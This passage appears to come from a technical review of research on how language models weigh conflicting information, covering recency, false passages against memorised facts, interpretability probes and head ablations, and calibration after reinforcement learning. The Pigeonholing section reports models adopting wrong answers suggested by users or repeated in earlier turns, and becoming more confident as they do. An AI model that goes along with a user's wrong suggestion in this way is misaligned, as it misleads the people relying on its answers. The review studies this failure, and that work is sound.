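The models had no common preference when the statements were grouped together at the start, but seven of the eight favoured the last statement when they were spread evenly. The claim that there is no general recency effect is based on the first column, which describes only one layout.

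In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) seem to find the opposite. They gave 39 models a list that assigned values to 46 categories and then kept changing them, so that "visual art" might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The models had to report either the first or the latest value in each category. Accuracy was about 94% on both tasks with three values per category, but with 300 it fell to 25% for the first values and 3% for the latest. With all list lengths combined, every model scored better on first values.

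This experiment measured only the models' answers. Chattaraj and Raj told the models which value to report, so an error means that the model failed to find it, whereas the models in the Xaltruvia test were free to choose. The two retrieval tasks also differ in difficulty, because the 46 first values stand together at the start of the list and the latest values are scattered among shuffled updates. In a long list, someone reading backwards would have to read about 200 lines, on average, to find the latest value for every category.

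Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement, because some models appear in both studies. Llama-3.2-3B strongly favoured the last statement when the Xaltruvia statements were near the end, but did much better on first values than on latest values in the list test. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same reversal. The difference in task is therefore the most likely explanation, but confirming this would take an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

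Chattaraj and Raj attribute the advantage of first values to how transformers distribute attention, but their results show that this advantage isn't inevitable. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. A model would score 22 if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. Since o1 still found every first value in a list of 13,800 lines, such a sudden collapse looks more like a misread instruction than a gradual loss of information.

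Naphade's evidence that earlier text has an advantage is much weaker. Each model read one paragraph for its initial answer and one against it, in both orders. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping the initial answer was 3.5% higher when the supporting paragraph came first. The questions concern real controversies, so the models already favored an answer before reading either paragraph, and the test shows only how order affects whether they keep that answer.

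Naphade reports these results as the probability of "Yes", rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. But in one of the published prompts, Naphade asks the model to write its probabilities as text, so some of the figures may be probabilities the model wrote, which can differ from its token probabilities.

### Training data that never separates the rules

Models may differ in these preferences because the preferences rarely lead to different answers in ordinary text. When a document updates a fact, the new value usually comes later and may appear only once, while the old value appears several times. A model could predict well by choosing either the latest value or the rarest.

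Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, made the two rules agree in every training document. Each document contained 45 to 55 statements assigning values to invented properties. It repeated one property's old value, gave the new value once and then asked for the current value. The researchers trained transformers with 26 million parameters under 25 settings, with three random seeds each. Each of the 75 networks answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

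To find out which rule a network followed, the researchers edited the test documents. Suppose a document states five times that a lamp is red and then once that it is blue. The edited version states once that it is red and then five times that it is blue. The last statement is the same, so blue is still correct. A network that uses the latest value should still answer blue, while one that uses the rarest value should switch to red.

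Liao and Liang measured how the edit changed the log odds of the old value against the new one. In one setting, the edit made the old value more likely in 9.8% of the test documents for one seed, 47.7% for another and 97.7% for the third. The three networks had the same design and the same kind of training data, and were equally accurate, yet repetition raised a value's probability in one and lowered it in another. In 13 of the 25 settings, the results for the three seeds differed by more than 30 percentage points.

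The preference could change during training without any change in accuracy. In one network, the share of documents in which the edit favoured the old value rose from 34% to 86% within 2,000 training steps, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

The timing of the networks' progress was more predictable. Early in training, some networks copied whatever value appeared at a fixed distance from the end. If the answer was equally likely to appear at any of three distances, this shortcut was right at most a third of the time. The networks learned to look up the property in question sooner when the old value appeared more often. In one set of runs, this took an average of 5,500 steps with three repetitions and 400 with twelve.

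A conflict can also move probability away from both the old and new values. In the most extreme case among the edited documents, the two values together kept only 59% of the probability. Liao and Liang don't report how the rest was distributed, so it could have gone to one other value or to many.

The experiment suggests that a large model's bias towards repeated or recent text may partly be an accident of its training run. This is still a conjecture, because the two rules usually, but not always, agree in ordinary text, and a large model could learn to prefer one of them even from rare exceptions.

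### A false passage against a known fact

According to Sadi, Tasin and Naeem's *From Architecture to Output* (2026), *ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models follow external evidence over their prior knowledge across many subjects. In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied prompts that state a false capital for a country and then ask what its capital is. Their results suggested that a model relies more on memory when the country is common in its training text.

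Fouilhé and colleagues repeated that experiment with 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. They classified the models' greedy answers and checked the classification against the log-probabilities of the two candidate answers. On average, the models gave the memorised answer to 30% of questions about capitals, 58% about official languages and 7% about company founders.

Some of the figures are low because the models had not memorised the correct answers. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, even when the prompt contained no false statement. Larger models had memorised more facts and tended to keep the memorised answer more often, although this trend was stronger in some model families than in others.

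Naphade also reports that evidence influences larger models less, shifting the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. These figures are meant to measure the size of each shift regardless of direction, but they almost equal the net changes in the models' average probabilities (0.007 and 0.078), in which shifts towards "Yes" and "No" cancel out. The real shifts may be much larger, since the evidence changed 12.1% of Llama's answers.

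Small changes to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of…" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, according to the results section of Fouilhé and colleagues' paper, though the abstract gives a maximum of 80. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but the same filler reduced this share in several other models. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models follow the text more often, typically by 19 points.

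### The same data with another architecture

Sadi and colleagues tested whether a model's architecture affects how it treats a false passage. They compared Pythia models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which are state-space models. A transformer can use every earlier token through attention, while a state-space model updates a fixed-size summary with each new token. The researchers compared models of roughly the same size, and both families were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

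The test used 111 facts, half of them national capitals. Sadi and colleagues placed a false version of each fact among unrelated true statements, in a text of 9 or 31 lines, and recorded the greedy answer. They did not measure probabilities. The table shows how often the models repeated the falsehood in the longer texts, counting only facts that both models in a pair had learned.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia | Mamba |
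|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 92% | 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 94% | 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 97% | 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95% | 75% |

When Sadi and colleagues instead counted all the facts that each transformer could recall by itself, every transformer with at least 410 million parameters, including four from the Qwen and SmolLM families, repeated the falsehood in 93.5–100% of cases. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer and no instruction tuning.

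Mamba's resistance might mean only that it failed to read the false line. To check this, the researchers planted true statements about facts the models had not learned. In the longer texts, the 790-million-parameter Mamba model repeated 14 of 14 correctly, and the largest repeated 7 of 8. Both could evidently find a planted line when they had no stored answer. The check can't rule out that they read the line less reliably when it contradicted a stored answer.

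It is also unsafe to treat 93.5–100% as the rate at which transformers follow false passages in general. Before each text, Sadi and colleagues gave two worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was doing what the prompt requested. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement in 99.7% of their short texts and 95.5% of their long ones. With Fouilhé and colleagues' bare prompt, which had no such examples, the same model did so in only 29% of cases. The two tests also used different facts and surrounding text, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

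The comparison within each pair is more reliable because both models received the same prompts. It shows that the training text alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on the passage versus its memory. It doesn't show that attention causes the difference, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in other parts of their design and in their training settings. Mamba's resistance also doesn't change steadily with size.

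### What would teach a model to use both sources

A simple calculation shows what kind of training data would reward a balance. Suppose that a passage is right with probability p and the model's memory with probability m. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that wrong answers are spread evenly over many alternatives. If the two sources disagree, the odds in favour of memory over the passage are

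m(1 − p) : p(1 − m)

When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the more reliable source is more likely to be right. If passages are right 95% of the time and memory is right 99% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 that memory is correct. If memory is right only 60% of the time, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the passage is correct. A well-calibrated model should therefore rely on memory for facts it knows well and on the passage otherwise.

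Training rewards this behaviour only if the data have three properties. Documents must repeat or build on their own statements, because otherwise consulting the earlier text would not improve the model's predictions. Some of those statements must be wrong, because if p were 1, the model should follow the passage in every conflict, however well it had learned the fact. Facts must also differ in how often they appear, so that the model learns some better than others. If m were the same for every fact, a fixed preference for one source would work as well as weighing the two case by case.

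The influence of frequency in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment partly fits this account. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital clearly prevailed more often for countries that are common in ordinary text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, trained on far more text than Pythia, may have stored even rare facts firmly. In the formula, m would then be close to 1 for nearly every country, so frequency would hardly matter. Alternatively, they suggest, their estimates of word frequency may not match Qwen3's training text.

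Post-training can also change how often a model gives its memorised answer instead of the one in a passage. The Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised answer 20.9 percentage points more often than the base models, while the Reasoning versions gave it 5 points less often. In Qwen3, post-training lowered the rate by 12.7 points. A developer who wants a model to answer from a search result rather than an outdated memory therefore can't assume that instruction tuning will help, and has to test the finished model with the prompts it will receive in use.

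## Signs of the conflict inside the network

A network can divide its probability between two answers without representing anywhere that its sources disagree. One part may raise the score of 96 while another raises the score of 21, and the softmax then gives each a share. But a network that spreads its probability evenly whenever two sources conflict has to compare them. Researchers have looked inside networks for signs of this comparison.

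At each position in the text, every layer of a transformer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Attention heads move information between positions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the hidden states, such as whether a passage contradicts the model's memory. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with causal edits, in which they change a hidden state, or switch off a head or neuron (ablation), and check whether the output changes. Edits can mislead because they can put the network into a state that no text would produce, so a good experiment compares them with similar edits to randomly chosen parts of the network.

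### A consistency check in the arithmetic networks

Wang and colleagues compared the internal values of their arithmetic networks on two sets of chains. In one set, the question and the step agreed. In the other, the question was correct but the number in the step was always wrong. The hidden state contrast is

HSC = (1/n) Σ | ‖hᵢ⁺‖∞ − ‖hᵢ⁻‖∞ |

where hᵢ⁺ is the last layer's hidden state at the answer in the i-th consistent chain, hᵢ⁻ is the same for the i-th inconsistent chain, and ‖h‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the list.

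The attention contrast compares the scores that the last layer's attention turns into weights:

AC = (1/n) Σ ‖ Hᵢ⁺W(Hᵢ⁺)ᵀ − Hᵢ⁻W(Hᵢ⁻)ᵀ ‖op

H contains the hidden states from the layer below, one row per token, and W is a learned matrix. Each product is a table with one attention score for every pair of tokens. The operator norm, ‖·‖op, is the largest factor by which the difference between the two tables can stretch a vector.

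In the main run, both contrasts rose sharply during the mixed phase and declined later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network encodes a consistency check, which they call implicit self-verification.

Because the wrong number is random, neither the question nor the step alone indicates which set a chain belongs to. Any systematic difference between the sets must therefore come from the combination of question and step.

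But HSC averages the absolute difference for each pair of chains, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out, and HSC can be high without any systematic difference between the two sets. If the largest value followed the same normal distribution in both sets, with a standard deviation of 1, HSC would still be about 1.13. A rise in HSC could therefore come entirely from the hidden states becoming more varied. Computing HSC between two sets of consistent chains would show how much of the rise has this cause.

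HSC also ignores everything except the largest absolute value, so the lists (5, 0, 1) and (0, −5, 1) have a contrast of 0 although they are very different. AC can increase while the attention stays the same, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax weights.

The network computes its output from the last layer's hidden state, so if the output is nearly certain on consistent chains and nearly uniform on conflicting ones, the hidden states must differ. Even a better measure of that layer would therefore add little to what the output already shows.

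The output is better evidence that the network compares its sources. Suppose a network only adds a fixed amount to the score of the question's answer and the same amount to the score of the step's answer. If this gives the shared answer a probability of 99% when the two agree, it gives each candidate about 34% when they conflict. The mixed rule requires about 1% for each. Addition alone can't produce the mixed rule, so a network that follows it must respond to the disagreement itself.

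Wang and colleagues did not edit the hidden states to test for causation, so it is still unknown whether an internal signal of disagreement causes the uncertainty. One way to test this would be to take the average difference between the two sets at an earlier layer and add it to the hidden states of a consistent chain. If the answer then spread over all 97 numbers, the signal would be a cause. The contrasts also decline later in the same run, as the network moves to skip-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of training leaves a lasting ability to check.

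### Memory against context

In large models, the early evidence came from probes. For *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B questions, each with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer the model had memorised. They trained a separate probe for each layer to tell which kind of passage the model had been given, using the hidden state just before the answer. Probes on the early layers did no better than chance. Accuracy rose from around the eighth layer and peaked at about 90% near the fourteenth.

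Another probe predicted which source the model would follow, and improved until about the sixteenth layer. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. The two probes' peaks are so close together that they are weak evidence for that order, and showing that later layers use the signal would require changing it and measuring the effect. The contradicting passages in the main dataset were made by replacing the correct name with another, so the probe may partly have detected names that didn't fit their surroundings. A test on similar passages about facts the model never learned would distinguish the two explanations.

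Also in 2024, Zhuoran Jin and others proposed that some attention heads promote memorised answers and others promote answers from the context. If so, removing heads of one kind should make the other kind's answers more likely. Li, Chen and Tong tested this idea in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), using Gemma-2B and questions about capital cities. Some prompts contained one false sentence, and others contained a paragraph supporting the falsehood. The table shows how switching off each of four influential heads changed the probabilities of the context's answer and the memorised answer.

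| Head switched off | Context's answer, false sentence | Context's answer, false paragraph | Memorised answer, false sentence | Memorised answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the context's answer after a sentence and hurt it after a paragraph. (The paper calls all four "context heads", though under the earlier proposal a head whose removal helps the context would be a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

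Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that the same heads contribute to both. The table supports a weaker claim, that a head's role depends on its input. For the stronger one, they give a theoretical example: a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that can both recall facts and copy words from the text. Its second head does both jobs. When a prompt calls for both at once, the memorised answer wins if

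exp(C₂) C₄ > exp(C₁) C₃

where C₁ and C₂ determine how much attention goes to the copied word and to the subject of the fact, and C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly each raises the score of its answer. No part of this network detects a conflict. The two contributions add up, and the larger one wins.

Removing several heads can backfire if a head's role depends on its input, because each removal changes the input to later heads. After a false paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but was only 0.14 with ten.

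To avoid this, Li and colleagues developed JuICE (Just Run Twice), which records the outputs of a few selected heads in one run of the model and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma's average share of correct answers rose from 11.3% to 75.3% after a false sentence and from 0.2% to 73.4% after a false paragraph. Editing the heads in a single run gave 59.4% and 52.7% respectively. JuICE can also make the model favour the context. On five other datasets, it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 45.0% to 66.2%.

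This is strong causal evidence that a few heads can determine which source the model follows. It doesn't show that the model detects a conflict, because the experimenter chooses in advance which source to strengthen.

### Entropy neurons under conflict

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons, which even out the output probabilities but barely change their order, also affect whether a model answers from context or memory. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the greedy answer came from the context, from memory or from neither. Then they fixed each entropy neuron at its average activation and recorded the answers again. Entropy neurons make up at most 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer; Phi-1.5 has 12.

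The edit changed the source of the answer in only 0.1–1.0% of prompts across five models, but at least 91% of the random sets of neurons produced a smaller change. The next table shows the share of prompts in each starting category where the model switched to the context's answer, with the averages for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | From neither source to context | From memory to context |
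|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, however, the effect is mainly on answers that had followed neither the context nor the model's memory. Only Mistral-7B shows a clear shift from answers based on memory to answers based on the context.

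The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons' activations about three standard deviations above their average, Llama-3-8B changed the source of its answer in 99.5% of prompts and Phi-1.5 in 1.0%. A change in nearly every answer more likely reflects general disruption than the neurons' normal role.

The experiment records only the top answer, so it can't show whether entropy neurons flatten the probabilities during a conflict. They could make two conflicting answers almost equally likely without changing which one is most likely.

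### Two answers in the weights

*Where Knowledge Collides* examines conflicts in which both answers come from training. The researchers invented 2,000 people and trained four models on their biographies. Half the people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of each model without the contradicting biographies.

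The logit lens applies the network's final scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, entropy measured this way fell similarly in both versions until about layer 40. It then continued towards 0 in the version without contradictions, but in the other it rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. In the other three models, the entropies of the two versions also diverged only in the last layers.

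This is much later than the signal Zhao and colleagues found, but the methods differ. A probe can pick up any pattern in the hidden states, while the logit lens shows only what already affects the model's word scores. The conflicts also differ, because here the prompt contains no contradicting text.

The researchers confirmed that the late layers affect the answer by replacing one attention layer's output with its output from the version without contradictions. Replacing the output of the most effective layer switched the answer in 21% of cases for GPT2-XL and 59–67% for the other models. On real facts that people dispute or that change over time, the same method switched only 14–43% of answers. JuICE, applied to 30 selected heads, switched 84–99% of the answers about invented people and 48–78% of those about real facts.

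The researchers also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. Editing only the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases switched 5–52% of the invented facts and 3–29% of the real ones. They found no evidence of a universal mechanism and suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and the strongest signal determines the answer. This resembles the theoretical network of Li and colleagues, where two contributions compete without any comparison.

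### Heads that react to a corrupted example

Jiao and colleagues placed one corrupted example among several correct ones. Their probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule most clearly in the models' early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed confident predictions only in the late layers. The researchers therefore propose that the models first encode the conflict and later fail to resolve it, and they looked for attention heads responsible for each stage.

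Vulnerability heads put a lot of attention on one example and change their output strongly when it is corrupted. The score for this is the product of two numbers: the head's average attention per token of the example, and the relative change in its output,

‖o(corrupted) − o(clean)‖ / ‖o(clean)‖

where o is the list of numbers that the head outputs. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, are those whose support for the correct rule over the corrupted one drops most when one example is corrupted.

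Switching off either kind of head improved accuracy on corrupted prompts in most tests. The largest gains were 11.1% for eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% for five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. These gains are relative, so a gain of 11.1% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 56%. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4–4.9%.

The gains were uneven, with none above 1.9% in Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads had no effect, but removing eight gave the largest gain of all. The heads evidently contribute to the errors but only partly account for them.

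A network that weighs all its examples has to react when one of them changes, so a high vulnerability score isn't necessarily a fault. The error is reacting too much. Susceptible heads fit the idea of a faulty resolution better, and they also carry over better between tasks. In Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic-operator and invented-word tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads, compared with four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Removing the susceptible heads found with invented words improved accuracy on the operator task by an average of 3.8%.

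### A signal of errors in reasoning

Phan and colleagues ran the kind of causal test that is missing for the arithmetic networks. From 1,000 mathematics questions, they built pairs of runs that both ended in the right answer. In one run, the reasoning was correct. In the other, the reasoning contained an inserted error and reached a wrong conclusion, but the model gave the right final answer without mentioning the error. They averaged the hidden states over the final answer and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of run. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a run with an error above one without in at least 99.6% of comparisons.

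The probe could be separating the runs almost perfectly because their text differs. One run contains an opening written by GPT-5, and its final answer may redo the calculation, while the other only has to summarise correct reasoning. Phan and colleagues report that runs with the same kind of corrupted reasoning also differed internally depending on whether the model recovered. This makes the style of the inserted text an unlikely explanation, but recovered and unrecovered answers also contain different words and numbers. Inserting an error-free opening by GPT-5 would be a more direct control.

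Phan and colleagues use the term "critique vector" for the average difference between the two kinds of run. Under the logit lens, the words the vector promotes most include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and "but" in the largest R1 model.

To steer a model, they add a multiple of this vector to its hidden states at a chosen layer while it writes:

h(steered) = h + αv

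Here v is the critique vector and α sets the strength and direction of steering. Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 77% of the problems with inserted errors. (The combined recovery rate of 63% reported earlier came from greedy decoding, whereas these runs used sampling.) Accuracy rose to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. Steering also improved models' ability to find mistakes in solutions they were given to check, by about 5% on one test, though it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions.

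Moving the vector in opposite directions changed recovery in opposite directions, which is good evidence that it influences how models handle errors. The vector may promote checking in general, without representing any particular mistake. A vector that promotes "Wait" could work much like adding the word itself, which also improved accuracy. On ordinary problems, where there is often no error to find, the gains were small and less consistent than the paper suggests. The accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter R1 model rose from 94.2% to 95.6% on MATH500 but fell from 71.3% to 70.3% on GSM8K.

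## Whether uncertainty warns of an unreliable answer

When the question and the step disagreed, the small arithmetic networks could go through a phase in which their output probabilities spread out. This suggests that high entropy might reveal which answers rest on contradictory input. Wang and colleagues take a related view and call the uncertainty that their networks encode a cornerstone for abilities such as self-verification. The argument needs four premises:

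1. The model registers that its inputs conflict.
2. Registering the conflict spreads the output probabilities.
3. The spread survives the rest of training.
4. An observer can tell this spread from uncertainty with other causes.

The hoped-for conclusion is that high entropy flags answers built on contradictory input, and that low entropy means the input was sound.

The claim about low entropy doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because input can be wrong without contradicting anything. If someone types 2×30−19 instead of 2×9−19, a competent network writes 60−19 and then 41. The step is consistent with the typed question, so the entropy is close to 0, but the answer to the intended question is wrong. Similarly, a single false passage about a subject the model never learned creates no conflict.

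There is fairly good evidence that models register conflicts. Probes can detect many conflicts from a model's hidden states, and models identify most contradictions between documents when asked about them. But a network can add up the contributions of two sources without comparing them, so some conflicts may leave no signal.

### Confidence after misleading input

In large models, a wrong answer in the context often makes the output less spread out. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted wrong answers into conversations in two ways. Either the user suggested the answer, or the conversation showed the model giving it in earlier turns. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did worse by an average of 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on programming. (The programming problems were ones that each model had failed at its first attempt, so the second figure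 may not hold for easier ones.)

Nam and colleagues also gave seven open models 50 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They sampled 50 answers per question and computed the entropy of those answers, which can be at most 2 bits.

| Model | No inserted answer | Two earlier wrong answers | Ten earlier wrong answers | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.892 | 0.645 | 0.003 | 0.903 |
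| Gemma-2-9B | 0.864 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.642 | 0.178 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.582 | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.302 | 0.756 | 0.152 | 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.159 | 0.997 | 0.479 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.783 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.306 |

The only increase is for Gemma-2-2B after a user's suggestion. The model repeated the suggestion in 35% of its errors, about the one in three expected by chance, so the suggestion probably had little influence on its choice. After ten earlier wrong answers, it repeated the inserted answer in 98% of its errors.

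These questions are hard for models of this size, so the models may often have had no firm answer for the inserted one to contradict. Entropy could then fall because the context supplied the missing answer. But Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how reliably a model first solved a question and how well it did after seeing wrong answers, so reliable knowledge evidently gave limited protection against them.

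Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) reached a similar conclusion for misleading passages in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*. The longer version, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), describes the experiment. They took 3,000 questions from two public datasets and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but wrong passages. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, a model built mainly for Arabic, answered each question 15 times without a passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one.

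Zhou and colleagues measured two kinds of uncertainty at each token. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question or the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They computed both from the K highest scores that the network produces before the softmax. If those scores are a₁ to a_K, the epistemic uncertainty is

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

so higher scores mean less uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues summarised each response by the average of its lowest token values, which describes its most confident part.

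They then selected the questions that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage and mostly wrongly with a misleading one. On these questions, EU fell and varied less, most clearly in Gemma3-12B. It should have risen if it warned of unreliable answers. In gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model that they tested separately, EU stayed fairly stable, which is better than falling but still gives no warning.

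Three features of the experiment weaken the result as evidence about conflicts. One is that EU depends on the size of the scores as well as the differences between them. With K = 2, two scores of 10 give an EU of 0.09 and two scores of 20 give 0.05, yet the softmax splits the probability evenly in both cases. A fall in EU therefore doesn't prove that entropy fell.

The selection of questions also matters. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. This excluded questions on which the misleading passage split the answers roughly evenly between right and wrong, which would be the best examples of a conflict that spreads probability across answers.

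The prompt told the models to answer only from the sources provided, so a model that confidently repeated a false passage was following its instructions. The results show that such confidence is a poor guide to whether a passage is true, which matters for any search tool with a similar prompt. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the models would do if they were free to weigh the passage against their memory.

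### What later training does to the spread

In the arithmetic networks, the spread of probability across answers can be temporary. In the main run, the networks left the mixed phase and ended in skip-step reasoning. Given 2×9−19 → 40−19, such a network puts nearly all its probability on 96, the answer to the question as originally written. This confidence is mostly justified, because the question is right in about 91% of such conflicts, but the low entropy does not indicate that the written step is wrong. The spread did last in the run with equal noise, so whether it lasts depends on the training data.

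Several studies find that the training large models receive after pretraining damages their calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how well a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer matched its accuracy. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on question answering, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

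Chain of thought also broke calibration. According to the paper's theory, a model should be calibrated when it can easily predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. This is harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are too confident when they assess answers they wrote themselves.

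Pretraining penalises a network heavily for giving the correct token a very low probability, so the network does best by keeping some probability on every plausible answer. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty instead. In the altered chain, the ideal probabilities are 91% for 96 and 8% for 21. A network that samples from those probabilities gets an average reward of about 0.83, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer. If it always outputs 96, it gets 0.91. When the two answers are equally likely, splitting the probability between them gets the same average reward as certainty, so the reward does not favour keeping the split. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that such training encourages guessing under uncertainty and can put most of the probability on single outputs.

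Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a proof that any optimal model under this reward puts all its probability on a single response. But if two responses are both correct, a model that splits its probability between them also earns the full reward. The proof therefore shows only that certainty is one of the optimal solutions, and other features of training must explain why models move towards it.

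The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but that product would normally be tiny for a long solution, so the plotted values may be averages per token or confidence that the model stated in words.

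One remedy is to reward calibration too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence after its answer and subtracts a penalty for miscalibration from the reward. The usual penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With this penalty, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, which gives an expected reward of p². That reward is still highest for the most likely answer, so in the altered chain the model should always answer 96 and state a confidence of 91%. The stated confidence then shows the uncertainty, even though the entropy of the answer can be 0.

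*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this method improved calibration and kept accuracy high. Ma and colleagues also found better calibration, but lower accuracy than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute the lower accuracy to a conflict between the two goals, since changes that raise accuracy in an overconfident model tend to worsen its calibration.

Their own method applies one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is based partly on the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same problem, which is steadier than a single success or failure. For Qwen3-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after, while accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

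The reward used in training also affects whether a model becomes overconfident or underconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards and found that they could push models in either direction. So current training methods often make models less well calibrated, but developers can influence this.

### Telling a conflict from other uncertainty

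Even where a conflict does raise entropy, so do hard questions, ambiguous questions and questions with several good answers. Suppose that 5% of prompts contain a conflict and half of those produce high entropy, as do 20% of the other prompts. Only 12% of the high-entropy answers then come from a conflict. Among the low-entropy answers, 3% still do, which is not much less than the 5% among all answers. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

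Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts could help, but *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that few methods for language models do so. A conflict can also produce both kinds. When the question and the step are equally reliable, even a perfect predictor splits its probability almost evenly between two answers, and no amount of training would remove this aleatoric uncertainty. A verification-only network is more uncertain than it has to be, and more training could reduce this epistemic part. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds that, in practice, the length of the prompt and the answer, and even the syntax, can distort token probabilities.

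Low entropy is equally ambiguous. In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, inserting an answer lowered entropy whether the answer was correct or wrong. The effect extends to open-ended questions. When sampled 50 times per question on one collection of user queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49.4 different responses, but only 7.9 after five earlier turns that repeated one of its own responses. Repeated samples can therefore agree because of what the prompt repeats.

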